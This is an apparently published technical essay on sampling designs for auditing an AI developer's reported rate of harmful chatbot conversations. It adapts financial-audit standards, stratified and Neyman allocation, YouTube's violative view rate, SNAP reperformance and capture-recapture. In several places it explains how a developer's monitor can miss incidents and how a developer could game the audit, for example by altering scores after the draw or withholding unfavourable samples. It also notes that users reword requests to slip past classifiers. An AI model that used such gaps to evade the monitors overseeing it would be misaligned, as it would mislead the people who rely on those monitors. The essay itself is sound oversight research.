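Financial auditors base the limit for a test of details on materiality, the size of error that would matter to someone relying on the accounts. The PCAOB tells them to ask how much misstatement an account could contain, when combined with errors elsewhere, without making the financial statements materially wrong.

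Control tests have no such basis for setting the tolerable rate. HUD OIG (2011), in its audit guide for US housing programs, states that this kind of sample does not require monetary materiality as an input, and accepts an exception rate of 5 to 10 percent. AICPA suggests 2 to 7 percent for a control on which the auditor relies heavily and 11 to 20 percent for one on which the auditor relies little. These figures depend on how much other checking the auditor plans to do. An incident-rate audit needs some other basis for the limit, because a 5 percent limit would allow two million incidents in the invented log, where the developer has reported 20,000.

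An auditor can set the tolerable rate at a multiple of the developer's reported rate. The hypothetical auditor uses a multiple of two. This approach suits the audit's purpose of checking whether a published number is roughly right, and the auditor can apply it to messages, users or agent runs without deciding how much harm is acceptable. The choice of multiple greatly affects how much work the audit takes.

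| Tolerable rate as a multiple of 5 per 10,000 | Sample size | Pass mark | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 112,000 | 56 | 5,600 hours |
| 1.5 | 34,000 | 17 | 1,700 hours |
| 2 | 12,000 | 6 | 600 hours |
| 3 | 5,200 | 3 | 260 hours |

The drawback is that the limit rises with the rate the developer reports. A developer that reports 50 incidents per 10,000 conversations is allowed up to 100, while one that reports 0.1 is allowed only 0.2, and the auditor must sample 600,000 conversations to check it. A developer that fears failing can publish a higher rate than it believes, which looks bad but raises the limit. There is also no principled reason to accept a twofold error but reject a threefold one. The auditor may choose two because 600 hours of work is feasible, and should say so if that is the reason.

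The limit can instead be a **harm threshold**, based on the number of incidents the public should accept. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, point out that even rare unsafe behavior is inevitable at the scale at which developers deploy these models. A limit of 40,000 incidents a quarter means 10 per 10,000 conversations for the invented developer, but 1 per 10,000 for a developer with ten times as many conversations. The developer can't loosen this limit by reporting a higher rate, and readers can compare it with harms they already understand.

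Any particular number is hard to justify, however. If one incident in 1,000 leads to a serious injury, 40,000 incidents mean 40 injuries, but at one in 100 they mean 400, and the log rarely shows which rate is closer. A fixed count also gives the largest developers the strictest rate, even if each of their users faces no more risk than other developers' users. A harm threshold may not test the published figure at all. If the threshold were 100 per 10,000, the auditor could pass the hypothetical developer after reading about 475 conversations and finding no more than one incident, although the true rate might be nearly 20 times the reported one.

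Setting a separate limit for each level of severity lets the auditor be strict about the worst failures, which a single limit counts the same as mild ones. But the worst failures tend to be rare, so testing for them takes larger samples. Williams and colleagues measured 4.6 extremism failures per 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies in production, against 63.4 for harassment and 322.3 for fabricated facts. To test each rate against a limit of twice its value, an auditor would have to read about 130,000 replies for extremism, 9,500 for harassment and 1,900 for fabricated facts.

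Testing more categories also gives an accurate report more chances to fail. If it has a 39 percent chance of failing each of three independent tests, it has a 78 percent chance of failing at least one. The auditor can compensate only with larger samples. Williams and colleagues faced a similar problem when they searched about 700,000 items for new kinds of misbehavior. Their stated threshold was 2.9 per 100,000, higher than the 0.4 the zero-find rule would give, because they assumed that their search would reliably detect a behavior only if it appeared at least ten times, and because they divided a 5 percent risk among as many as ten new kinds.

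Reading randomly sampled conversations won't work for the rarest and most dangerous failures. Kaur concludes that for harms below a certain rate, developers and regulators should stop asking for larger tests and look for other kinds of evidence. Angell and colleagues offer one kind. They steer a model toward harmful output and use statistical methods for rare events to estimate how likely that output would be without the steering. This estimates what the model could do with a given prompt, so it can supplement a log audit but not replace it.

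A reasonable compromise is to set the tolerable rate at a multiple of the reported rate, capped by a harm threshold, and to report the most serious incidents separately without claiming to have measured their rate. Ideally, neither the developer nor an auditor it pays would choose these numbers. Regulators have set such numbers in other fields. A US fuel rule reprinted by J. J. Keller specified 95 percent confidence, an expected error rate of zero and a tolerable rate of 10 percent, which gave a sample of 29 for any population above 65.

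The limit for the sample may also have to be lower than the limit for the published claim. When the auditor samples only part of an account, PCAOB ordinarily expects a lower tolerable misstatement for that part, in case there are errors in the rest. Suppose the developer's claim covers all its conversations, but the auditor cannot read 3 percent of them and thinks their incident rate could be as high as 50 per 10,000. The tolerable rate for the readable part is then

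(10 − 0.03 × 50) / 0.97 = 8.8 per 10,000

and the sample grows from 12,000 to about 18,000. A small gap in the log can therefore add half as much reading again. The invented auditor avoids this by limiting the conclusion to conversations that the auditor can read, and keeps the limit at 10.

### Relying on the developer's safeguards

The sample could be much smaller if the auditor had other reasons to trust the reported rate. The audit risk model from AS 2315, introduced earlier, shows by how much:

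AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

The next table keeps the overall risk (AR) at 5 percent and the inherent risk (IR) at 100 percent. It uses a control risk (CR) of 50 percent, which means the developer's controls would miss a tolerable-sized error half the time. The allowable risks come from PCAOB, and the last two columns add the sample size each would require in the invented audit.

| Risk that other checks miss the error (AP) | Allowable risk for the sample (TD) | Conversations to read | Pass mark |
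|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No sample may be necessary | 0 | None |
| 30% | 33% | 3,440 | 2 |
| 50% | 20% | 5,520 | 3 |
| 100% | 10% | 8,000 | 4 |

An auditor who trusted both the developer's controls and the other checks could thus approve the rate without reading any conversations. Financial auditors do make large reductions of this kind. One firm told Christensen and colleagues that it would accept 30 percent confidence from the sample, or a 70 percent risk of incorrect acceptance, when inherent and control risks were low and its analytical procedures were effective.

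The sample size is sensitive to its inputs, which are judgments. The AICPA suggests a control risk of 20 to 70 percent when "moderate reliance" is warranted. With no other checks, the hypothetical auditor would read about 3,900 conversations at 20 percent and 9,900 at 70 percent.

AI auditors can also easily rely on the wrong safeguard. A filter that blocks dangerous replies may lower the true incident rate, but it does not ensure that the developer counts the incidents that get through. Auditors also cannot use the monitor that produces the count as evidence that the count is accurate.

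A relevant control would be a team that regularly reviews a random sample of the conversations the monitor did not flag. If the true rate were 10 incidents per 10,000 conversations and the monitor caught half of them, a team that reviewed 1,500 unflagged conversations a quarter would have a 47 percent chance of finding no missed incidents that quarter. That chance could justify setting control risk at about 50 percent, provided the team recognized every incident it read and the developer acted even if the team found only one. If the team reviewed 15,000 conversations a quarter, it would almost certainly find several missed incidents.

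Other checks on the total may be weaker than they look. Comparing the rate with last quarter's won't reveal an understatement if the monitor missed half the incidents in both quarters. An outside auditor could rerun public conversations through the developer's model, as Williams and colleagues did with the WildChat collection. Their estimates differed from production rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, so this method is too imprecise to reveal a twofold understatement.

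If the auditor assumes a CR of 50 percent and an AP of 30 percent, but neither the controls nor the other checks work, the risk of approving a report at the tolerable rate is 33 percent instead of 5 percent. The model also treats the risks as independent, although the monitor, the team that rereads its work and the auditor could all miss the same kind of incident. Until the developer can show that it has a working check on its count, the auditor should set both CR and AP at 100 percent and read the full 12,000.

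## Dividing the logs into strata and allocating the sample

A simple random sample gives every conversation the same chance of selection, but the auditor usually knows beforehand that some conversations are far more likely than others to be incidents. To use that knowledge, the auditor divides the log into strata of similar conversations and samples each stratum separately. This can give a much more precise estimate for the same amount of reading.

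### The audit rules on strata

Paragraph .22 of AS 2315 says auditors may be able to reduce the sample size by separating items into relatively homogeneous groups. It lists the items' recorded value, the controls involved in processing them, and special considerations that apply to some of them as common bases for grouping. In an interaction log, the auditor could group conversations by the monitor's verdict, the safety filters they passed through, or the product. Grouping by model version also makes sense if the incident rate may have changed during the quarter.

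IAASA says stratification aims to reduce variability within each stratum, so that a smaller sample carries the same sampling risk. It also says that results from a stratum apply only to that stratum. In its example, 20 percent of the items make up 90 percent of an account's value, and an auditor who samples only those items still needs other evidence about the remaining 10 percent of the value, unless it is immaterial. An AI auditor who reads only the conversations that the monitor flagged has the same problem on a larger scale, because the results don't apply to the unflagged conversations.

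Under paragraph .21, the auditor individually examines any item for which accepting sampling risk is not justified, such as one that could contain an error as large as the tolerable misstatement. A single conversation cannot affect an incident rate that much, because it adds at most one incident to the count. The auditor might still read every conversation that the developer passed on to the police or emergency services. Reading 150 of them would take less than eight hours.

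The auditor has to keep items examined in full separate from the sample, because mixing the two can bias the estimated rate. In *You Get What You Sample*, Zhang, Yang and Pellegrino (2026) measured security flaws on 500,000 websites and compared several ways of choosing a subset. Random, systematic and stratified samples gave estimates close to the true rate, but estimates from the most popular sites alone were off by as much as 10.6 percentage points. Adding randomly chosen sites to a block of popular ones did not remove the bias.

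### How much to read in each stratum

Barnett (2021), in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, introduces the problem with an opinion poll of 200 people. A policy has 5 percent support in a group that makes up 90 percent of the population and 50 percent support in the remaining group. A simple random sample has a margin of error of 4.1 percentage points. Interviewing 180 people from the large group and 20 from the small one, in proportion to their sizes, cuts this to 3.6, and interviewing 160 and 40 cuts it to 3.4. Oversampling the small group helps because its members are evenly split, which makes each answer harder to predict.

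The general rule is **optimal allocation**, or Neyman allocation. Liu (2019), in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, traces it to a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman. The sample size for stratum h is

n_h = n × W_h S_h / (W_1 S_1 + W_2 S_2 + …)

Here n is the total sample size, W_h is the stratum's share of the population, and S_h is its standard deviation, a measure of how much its items differ. If each item either is or is not an incident and the stratum's incident rate is p_h, then

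S_h = √(p_h (1 − p_h))

In Barnett's poll, the rule assigns 41 of the 200 interviews to the small group, almost exactly what he chose.

When incidents are rare, S_h is close to the square root of the incident rate. If one stratum has 100 times the incident rate of another, the auditor should therefore read 10 times as large a fraction of its logs.

The formula requires the incident rate in each stratum, which the auditor does not yet know. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) discusses the same problem in studies where people score essays. The ideal strata depend on variances that are unknown before scoring, so researchers use a language model's predictions instead. An auditor can use the monitor's scores and results from earlier audits in the same way.

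### YouTube's Violative View Rate

YouTube has published a rate of this kind for years. Its Violative View Rate is the percentage of video views that go to videos breaking its Community Guidelines. Barnett's assessment of the method, which Google commissioned and paid for, relied on the company's descriptions and not on its data or code.

As of 2021, a machine-learning classifier gave videos a score between 0 and 1. A higher score meant that a violation was more likely, though the score was not a probability. YouTube divided the scored videos into four strata and put videos with no score into a fifth. A video might have no score because it was uploaded very shortly before the sampling. Leaving out such videos would have biased the result if new uploads broke the rules more often than older ones.

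Every day, YouTube drew a random sample of views from each stratum, so a video's chance of selection was proportional to its number of views. Trained reviewers judged each sampled video, and YouTube combined the violation rates from the five strata into an overall estimate. It reset the sample sizes daily, using the violation rates from the previous 90 days. If violations became more common among low-scoring videos, reviewers would soon watch more of them. Barnett suggested considering a shorter period, such as 30 days, since a 90-day average is a poor estimate of current rates when they are changing quickly.

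To test the design, Barnett invented a population of views similar to YouTube's and applied the optimal allocation to a day's sample of 4,000.

| Stratum | Share of all views | Violation rate | Views sampled | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 80% | 0.05% | 2,098 | 52.5% |
| Low risk | 10% | 0.50% | 828 | 20.7% |
| Middle risk | 5% | 1.0% | 584 | 14.6% |
| High risk | 1% | 5.0% | 256 | 6.4% |
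| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 234 | 5.9% |
| Total | 100% | 0.20% | 4,000 | 100% |

The estimate is correct on average, at 0.20 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points. A simple random sample of 4,000 views would have a standard deviation of about 0.071 points, and would have to grow to about 6,900 views to match the stratified sample's precision. Nearly all of the gain comes from the unequal allocation. If each stratum's share of the sample equaled its share of views, the standard deviation would be 0.070 points, almost the same as without strata.

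Barnett's invented population seems realistic. Over a 91-day quarter, these daily samples would give a margin of error of about 0.011 points, close to the 0.010 points that YouTube published for early 2021, when its estimated rate was 0.18 percent. (Barnett's conclusion gives the rate as about 0.01 percent, apparently confusing it with the margin of error.) Liu, who described YouTube's sampling as an insider two years earlier, reported that the method more than tripled the number of violating videos in the sample and narrowed the confidence interval by more than 30 percent.

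More strata would have helped very little. When Barnett split each of the four scored strata in two, the standard deviation fell only from 0.054 to 0.052 points. Liu also points out that with fewer strata, fewer videos move from one stratum to another when a company retrains its classifier.

It is unclear how much of this design YouTube still uses. In its public explanation of the rate, YouTube describes sampling viewed videos and sending them to reviewers, but does not mention strata or classifier scores. It excludes spam and livestreams from the rate, and states that the confidence interval does not account for reviewers' mistakes. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* page adds only that YouTube keeps improving the method. YouTube's log of changes to its enforcement reports, which runs to December 2025, lists no change in sampling, although it includes a note that a stricter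 gambling policy slightly raised the rate in 2025.

The definition of a view may also have changed. A new way of counting views of Shorts, YouTube's short videos, took effect in March 2025 but did not apply to the Violative View Rate. Combs (2026) reported in *YouTube to change how it counts video views* that public view counts would change again from 24 August 2026. If that change applies to the Violative View Rate, rates from before and after it will not be comparable. Barnett's account is therefore best read as a well-documented precedent from 2021.

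*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system, which Pinterest has used to estimate rates daily for over a year. Each item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and its risk score, and there are no strata. Items without a score get a substitute, such as the day's median, and a small constant in the formula keeps every item's chance above zero. With the scores, the share of violating items in the sample was 6 to 11 times as high as with selection by views alone.

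### The strata in the worked example

In the invented audit, the developer's monitor gives almost every conversation a risk score and flags those that score above a threshold. It flagged 40,000 conversations in the quarter, including all 20,000 reported incidents. Another 400,000 conversations had high scores but fell below the threshold. The remaining 39.56 million had low scores or, in a few cases, no score.

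The auditor needs a planning rate for each stratum. The report implies that half of the flagged conversations are incidents, but the auditor assumes 40 percent, in case some of the developer's entries do not meet the definition. The auditor also assumes the developer missed some incidents, and so plans for rates of 1 percent among the high-score conversations and 0.02 percent among the rest. These rates imply about 27,900 incidents, or 7 per 10,000, which is above the reported 5 but below the tolerable 10.

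Under these assumptions, the earlier planned sample is too small. If the true rate is 7 per 10,000, which is within the tolerable rate, the developer would pass only about 27 percent of the time with a simple random sample of 12,000 conversations and a pass mark of six incidents. A simple random sample planned for an expected rate of 7 per 10,000 would need about 31,400 conversations. The auditor instead chooses a stratified sample of 20,000, which takes 1,000 hours to read. Optimal allocation assigns 633, 1,286 and 18,080 conversations to the three strata, and the auditor rounds these figures.

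| Stratum | Conversations | Planning rate | Incidents implied | Conversations to read | Conversations represented by each one read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40,000 | 40% | 16,000 | 600 | 67 |
| High score, not flagged | 400,000 | 1% | 4,000 | 1,400 | 286 |
| All others | 39,560,000 | 0.02% | 7,912 | 18,000 | 2,198 |
| Total | 40,000,000 | 0.07% | 27,912 | 20,000 | |

About 300 of the 600 flagged conversations should be on the developer's incident list, so the sample also provides the small check for false entries recommended earlier. The pass mark of six no longer applies, because the auditor now expects about 240 incidents among the flagged conversations alone and has to weight each incident by the number of conversations it represents.

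Ninety percent of the reading goes to the unflagged conversations, where the auditor expects to find only three or four incidents in 18,000 conversations, or one for every 250 hours of reading. The auditor reads so many of them because this stratum is so large that it accounts for most of the uncertainty about the total, even though it has the fewest incidents per conversation. As the last column of the table shows, one incident more or less in the sample changes the estimated total by about 2,200 if it is among the unflagged conversations, but by only 67 if it is among the flagged ones.

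The next table compares ways of dividing the same 20,000 conversations. The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error in the estimated rate.

| Method | Flagged | High score | All others | Incidents expected in the sample | Standard error (per 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 20 | about 200 | about 19,780 | 14 | 1.87 |
| In proportion to stratum size | 20 | 200 | 19,780 | 14 | 1.64 |
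| Equal numbers | 6,667 | 6,667 | 6,667 | 2,735 | 1.72 |
| Optimal allocation, rounded | 600 | 1,400 | 18,000 | 258 | 1.09 |
| Mostly suspicious conversations | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 4,090 | 4.42 |

The optimal allocation is as precise as a simple random sample of about 58,000 conversations. Reading mostly suspicious conversations turns up by far the most incidents but gives the worst estimate, because the auditor learns little about the 39.56 million others. Reading all 40,000 flagged conversations would take 2,000 hours and reduce the standard error only from 1.09 to 1.08.

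The planning rates do not have to be accurate. The formula would have assigned the large stratum about 17,400 conversations if the auditor had assumed a rate of 0.01 percent, and about 18,700 at 0.05 percent. But a planning rate of zero would be a serious mistake, because the formula would then assign no conversations to that stratum, which holds 99 percent of the log. Liu notes that a zero rate can easily arise when an earlier sample found no violations in a low-risk group.

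### Why value-weighted selection carries over badly

Financial auditors can also focus on larger items by using value-weighted selection, which Appendix 1 of ISA 530 describes. They treat each dollar in an account as a sampling unit, pick dollars at random, and examine the invoice or balance that contains each dollar picked. An invoice for $50,000 is then 100 times as likely to be selected as one for $500.

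*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) develops a modern version. The method estimates the share of an account's recorded value that is wrong, to a chosen precision and at a chosen level of risk. The auditor checks transactions one at a time, selecting each with a probability proportional to its recorded value. For every possible value of the misstated share, a computer runs a series of imaginary bets against it. Bets against the true value don't make money on average, and the chance that they ever multiply the original stake by 20 is at most 5 percent. The auditor rules out any value for which the bets multiply the stake by 20, and stops when the remaining range is narrow enough.

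The 5 percent risk covers the whole series of checks, so the auditor can look at the results after every transaction without increasing it. Being able to do this would also be useful when sampling AI logs sequentially. In simulations, selection by value needed fewer checks than uniform selection when a few transactions held most of the money. The two methods performed about equally well when most transactions were large.

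Value-weighted selection works because an invoice's amount is known before the audit and limits the possible error. As Shekhar and colleagues point out, a company that records a sale of $500 can overstate it by at most $500. A conversation has no comparable figure, since its severity is unclear until someone reads it. Length is a poor substitute because a chatbot can give lethal advice in two lines.

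The auditor could base selection on the severity grades the developer has already assigned, but these exist only for incidents the developer noticed. An incident the developer missed would have a severity of zero, so it could not be selected. Grades predicted by a classifier would avoid this problem if the classifier gave every conversation a grade above zero, but these grades are guesses, and the actual harm could exceed them by any amount.

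A published incident rate also counts every incident equally, so an auditor has no reason to favor severe ones when estimating it. Shekhar and colleagues' method would select all transactions with equal probability if they had the same value. Weighting makes sense when the published figure gives items different weights and the auditor knows those weights in advance. YouTube and Pinterest can select by views because their rates measure views. Similarly, an auditor testing a rate per reply could select conversations in proportion to how many replies they contain.

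### Strata that depend on the developer's classifier

The worked example forms its strata from the scores of the developer's own monitor, which the audit is partly meant to test. The auditor uses the scores to decide where to read, not what counts as an incident. Each stratum's sample is random, and the auditor weights its results by the stratum's true size, so even worthless scores would leave the estimate correct on average, though less precise.

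If the high scores don't help predict incidents, and the roughly 11,900 unflagged incidents are spread evenly over all the unflagged conversations, the standard error rises from 1.09 to 1.29 per 10,000. If the flags don't help either, it rises to 1.95, slightly worse than the 1.87 of a simple random sample. The auditor therefore risks very little by using the monitor's scores, mainly because most of the conversations the auditor reads come from the large stratum anyway.

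Other work supports this. Dobi and colleagues made the risk scores in a simulation progressively less accurate. The error in the average estimate stayed below 0.3 percent of the true rate, while the confidence interval widened by 27 percent and then by 63 percent. In *Active Measurement*, Hamilton, Lai and colleagues (2025) also use a model's predictions to choose items for human labeling. They obtain an unbiased estimate and improve the model as the labels come in. Shekhar and colleagues use scores of unknown accuracy only to adjust the estimate. Their method uses the items already checked to estimate how much weight to give the scores. It gives them almost none if they are useless, and the stated risk holds whether they are useful or not.

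Giving the scores too much weight can make sampling less efficient. In the same simulation by Dobi and colleagues, selecting items in proportion to the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as selecting them in proportion to the score itself. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which proposes a way to check that a contractor trained a language model as promised, found a similar problem. When the training records contained no sign of tampering, concentrating on suspicious-looking steps took more checks than choosing steps uniformly.

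More seriously, incidents may be concentrated among the conversations that the classifier fails to flag. Liu warns that people who upload forbidden videos may shift toward material that the classifier finds hard to detect, and people seeking dangerous help from a chatbot can do the same by rewording their requests. Liu suggests drawing part of the sample, typically between a tenth and a half, without using the scores. The invented audit already has similar protection, because each conversation in the large stratum has a 1 in 2,198 chance of selection, not much lower than the 1 in 2,000 chance in a simple random sample.

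If the monitor had missed another 20,000 incidents in that stratum, the true rate would be 12 per 10,000. The auditor would then expect to find about 13 incidents there instead of 4, which would raise the estimate and increase its standard error to about 2.0.

The usual formula for the standard error can also make a stratified estimate look more precise than it is when the sample contains few incidents. In one of Liu's examples, with a sample of 1,000 videos, the formula's standard error was on average 40 percent too small when no violations turned up in the low-risk group. The invented auditor has about a 3 percent chance of finding no incidents in the 18,000 conversations. The formula would then imply that the large stratum was certainly free of incidents, although a stratum with about 6,600 incidents would still have a 5 percent chance of yielding none in the sample. The auditor therefore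 has to calculate the upper bound by a method that allows for small or zero counts.

The protection against bias also depends on the auditor controlling the selection. If the developer could change the scores after learning which conversations the auditor had drawn, or supply the wrong number of conversations for each stratum, the weights and the estimate would be wrong. The auditor should take a fixed copy of the scores and flags, count each stratum directly from the log, and draw the sample with random numbers that the developer cannot predict. Every conversation, including those without a score, has to belong to exactly one stratum. If the classifier could not score a million conversations in some language, and 50 per 10,000 of them were incidents, the audit would miss 5,000 incidents by leaving them out. It would be better to give that many unscored conversations their own stratum, as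 YouTube did.

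## Using samples the developer has already selected

By the time an audit begins, the developer's staff have usually read thousands of conversations. They have checked what the monitor flagged, looked into user complaints, hired testers to provoke failures (red-teaming), and perhaps recently reviewed a random sample. Reusing this work could save the auditor a lot of reading. But someone chose many of these conversations because they looked suspicious or interesting, and the incident rate among those depends heavily on who chose them.

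### What the audit rules allow

*AS 1105*, PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, lists three ways to choose what to test: taking every item, selecting specific items, and sampling. Specific items include those that are suspicious, unusual or risk-prone, or have a history of error. Most of what a safety team reads fits this description. PCAOB states that results from such items "cannot be projected to the entire population". An auditor can project from a sample only if every item had a chance of selection, as AUASB also requires, and the auditor needs to know that chance to calculate the projection.

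Errors found outside the sample still count. Under AS 2315, the PCAOB has auditors add the errors from items they examined in full to the projection from the sample, and consider known errors from other work together with the projected ones. An incident found through a complaint therefore adds one to the total. The auditor should remove conversations containing such incidents from the population before sampling the rest, so that none is counted twice.

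Red-team transcripts usually add nothing to the incident count, because the testers' conversations are outside the population of ordinary use. Reviewers can still use them to learn what a failure looks like. But they are a poor guide to rates, and so are real prompts chosen for being difficult. Williams and colleagues tested a set of prompts that OpenAI had kept because they once led to misbehavior. For categories whose rates changed by at least half between models, predictions based on these prompts got the direction of change right 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 92 percent for predictions based on a uniform sample of ordinary conversations.

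Last quarter's random sample could not have included any of this quarter's conversations. The PCAOB says the selection method should ideally be able to draw from the entire period under audit. An old result can still inform the expected rate used in planning, and it is often a good guess. Williams and colleagues found that assuming no change from the previous model was more accurate than their own forecasts in 9 of 20 categories. But rates in 11 of the 20 had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and no one could have told which ones from the old figures.

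### Five hundred reviewed conversations

Suppose the developer hands over 500 conversations that its staff have already reviewed, 200 of which they judged to be incidents. If those judgments are correct, the conclusions the auditor can draw depend on how the staff chose the 500.

| How staff chose the 500 | Incidents the auditor can infer | Conversations covered |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the flagged stratum | 16,000, give or take 1,700 | The 40,000 flagged |
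| By hand | 200 | The 500 themselves |
| At random, with unequal but recorded chances | 13,250, give or take 2,700 | The 40,000 flagged |

If the developer drew the 500 conversations at random from the flagged stratum, the auditor can apply the 40 percent rate to all 40,000 flagged conversations, which gives about 16,000 incidents. The developer reported 20,000, all of them flagged, so around 4,000 entries on its list probably do not meet the definition. The auditor still learns nothing about the 39.96 million unflagged conversations. At best, the 500 replace most of the 600 flagged conversations the auditor planned to read, which saves only 25 hours out of 1,000.

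The auditor should also check that the draw was random. In *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) examined 2,000 sentences that researchers had used to test a word list for detecting grievances. Half were labelled "random", but all of those had scored close to zero on the word list, which would be very unlikely in a truly random sample. An auditor can catch this kind of mistake by comparing the scores, dates and languages of the 500 with those of the whole stratum, and by rerunning the program that drew the sample.

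If the staff picked the conversations by hand, the auditor knows only that the log contains at least 200 incidents. These are still worth comparing with the developer's list, since any that are missing from it are proven omissions. But using them to estimate the total could produce a badly wrong figure. Suppose all 500 conversations came from user complaints about low-score conversations, and the auditor's own random sample of 18,000 from that stratum contains four incidents. Scaling up those four gives about 8,800 incidents, and adding the 200 known ones gives 9,000. Pooling the two sets, with 204 incidents in 18,500 conversations, would give 436,000. Pooling can also make the estimate too low. If the developer contributed 18,000 conversations it knew to be clean, the projection would fall by half.

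An auditor can collect both random and selected samples as long as they stay separate. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied how often people's messages to an AI companion depend on something outside the current thread. In a random sample, only 40 messages (3.4 percent) did, too few to study closely. The study therefore added a second sample with a high share of such messages, but used only the random sample to measure how common they are.

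The last row of the table relies on **inverse-probability weighting**, which the auditor also uses for the stratified sample. Suppose a program drew 400 of the 10,000 flagged conversations with the highest scores, and 100 of the other 30,000. Each conversation's chance of selection, π, was then 1 in 25 or 1 in 300. The auditor counts each incident as 1/π incidents:

estimated total = sum of 1/π over the incidents in the sample

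If 170 of the 200 incidents came from the high-score group, the total is 170 × 25 + 30 × 300 = 13,250. Ignoring the weights would give 16,000, which is too high because the sample contains too many of the riskiest conversations. As a check, the weights of all 500 conversations add up to the size of the stratum, as they should (400 × 25 + 100 × 300 = 40,000).

The program has to record each conversation's chance of selection at the time, since nobody can reliably reconstruct it from a reviewer's memory of having "mostly looked at the bad ones". Very small chances also make the estimate unstable. Suppose the program had drawn 400 conversations from the whole flagged stratum and 100 from the 39.96 million unflagged ones, and the sample contained 200 incidents. The estimate would be 20,000 incidents if all 200 were flagged, but about 420,000 if one of them was not.

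### Re-reading part of the developer's sample

The developer's staff may have misjudged some of the 500. The PCAOB tells auditors to test the accuracy and completeness of information a company produces, or the controls over it. One way to do this is reperformance, which means independently repeating a procedure the company's staff carried out. If the developer's sample is actually random, the auditor can re-read a random part of it and use the disagreements to correct the rest.

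The US government does this on a large scale for SNAP, its main food-aid program. States review a random sample of their own cases for payment errors, and federal staff re-read some of them. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance*, put the re-read share at about a third, while GAO's *Improper Payments* (2024) puts it at about half. The formula for combining the two readings is in the federal regulations, under eCFR's *Determination of State agency program performance*:

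y′ = y + b(X − x)

Here y is the average error the federal staff found in the re-read cases, x is the average error the state found in the same cases, and X is the average error the state found in its full sample. The coefficient b measures how closely federal findings follow state findings.

Suppose the 500 are a random draw from the flagged stratum and the invented auditor re-reads 100 of them, also chosen at random. The developer's staff had called 42 of these incidents. The auditor agrees about 40 and finds 8 more among the 58 that the staff had passed, so y is 48 percent, x is 42 percent and X is 40 percent. For yes-or-no findings, b is the difference between two shares, 40/42 and 8/58, or 0.81. The corrected rate is

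0.48 + 0.81 × (0.40 − 0.42) = 0.464

or about 18,500 incidents in the stratum, compared with 16,000 from the staff's verdicts alone. This estimate is about as precise as one from reading 200 conversations afresh, for half the work.

Reperformance saves much less work when incidents are rare. About 12 percent of SNAP benefits in 2023 were improper payments, according to GAO, so a few hundred cases contain plenty of errors to compare. Suppose the developer's staff had read 18,000 random low-score conversations and found four incidents. The auditor re-reads 1,000 of the other conversations and finds no missed incidents. At a 5 percent risk, the staff could still have missed up to 3 incidents per 1,000 conversations, or about 119,000 across the stratum, three times the tolerable total. The auditor would have to re-read most of the 18,000 to gain much assurance, and might as well draw a new sample.

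The SNAP checks also went badly wrong at one time. States earned bonuses for low error rates and paid penalties for high ones. In 2015 the USDA Office of Inspector General reported that states had hired consultants who taught reviewers to keep working on a case after finding an error, to try to shrink the error. One state cut a $164 overpayment to $84 after a consultant suggested averaging child-support income over a longer period than usual and asking the family about unreported child-care costs. Seven states' reported error rates fell by an average of 55 percent from the year before they hired a consultant to the year after. The inspectors attributed the drop mainly to the consultants, though the agency that runs SNAP disputed parts of the report.

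Federal re-reading should have exposed this, but in fiscal year 2011 the re-readers disagreed in only 129 of 20,022 cases. The inspectors took a random sample of 60 re-reviews and judged 27 of them inadequate, largely because the re-readers had relied on the partial files states sent them. Near-perfect agreement can therefore mean that the second reader saw only the material the first one selected. An AI auditor should take the conversations straight from the log, with their full context, and read them before seeing the developer's verdicts.

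The auditor must also make sure that the developer has not dropped unfavorable conversations from its sample. If a state completes a share C of its required reviews and C is below 98 percent, the SNAP rule raises the state's error rate by 2(1 − C) standard errors. This penalty is too weak to copy. If the invented developer withheld 50 of the 500 conversations and the rate among the other 450 was 40 percent, the penalty would add about half a percentage point. If all 50 were incidents, the true rate for all 500 would be 46 percent.

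### Estimating the total from two incomplete lists

The auditor may have two separately compiled lists of incidents, such as the monitor's and one from user complaints. The auditor can then use **capture-recapture**, a method biologists use to count animals. They catch, mark and release some fish, then check how many fish in a second catch have marks. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* traces the method to papers from 1896 and 1930.

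 The standard formula, known as Lincoln–Petersen, is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of incidents on both. Suppose the developer's list has 20,000 incidents, user complaints yield 1,000 confirmed ones, and 820 are on both. The monitor caught 82 percent of the incidents that users complained about. If it caught the same share of all incidents, the total is 20,000 × 1,000 / 820, or about 24,400. That is 6.1 per 10,000, well below the tolerable rate.

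The calculation assumes that being on one list makes an incident neither more nor less likely to be on the other. This is often false, because a blatant failure is easy for both a monitor and a user to notice. The next table shows how the same lists could arise if the true total were 40,000.

| | Obvious incidents | Subtle incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the log | 20,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
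| On the developer's list | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| In user complaints | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| On both | 810 | 10 | 820 |

The monitor catches 90 percent of the obvious incidents but only 10 percent of the subtle ones, and users are also nine times as likely to report an obvious one. Almost all the incidents in the overlap are therefore obvious, so the monitor appears to catch a much larger share of incidents than it does, and the formula's estimate is about 15,600 too low. The usual 95 percent interval, calculated with Chapman's small-sample correction, runs from about 23,700 to 25,100 and doesn't account for this error.

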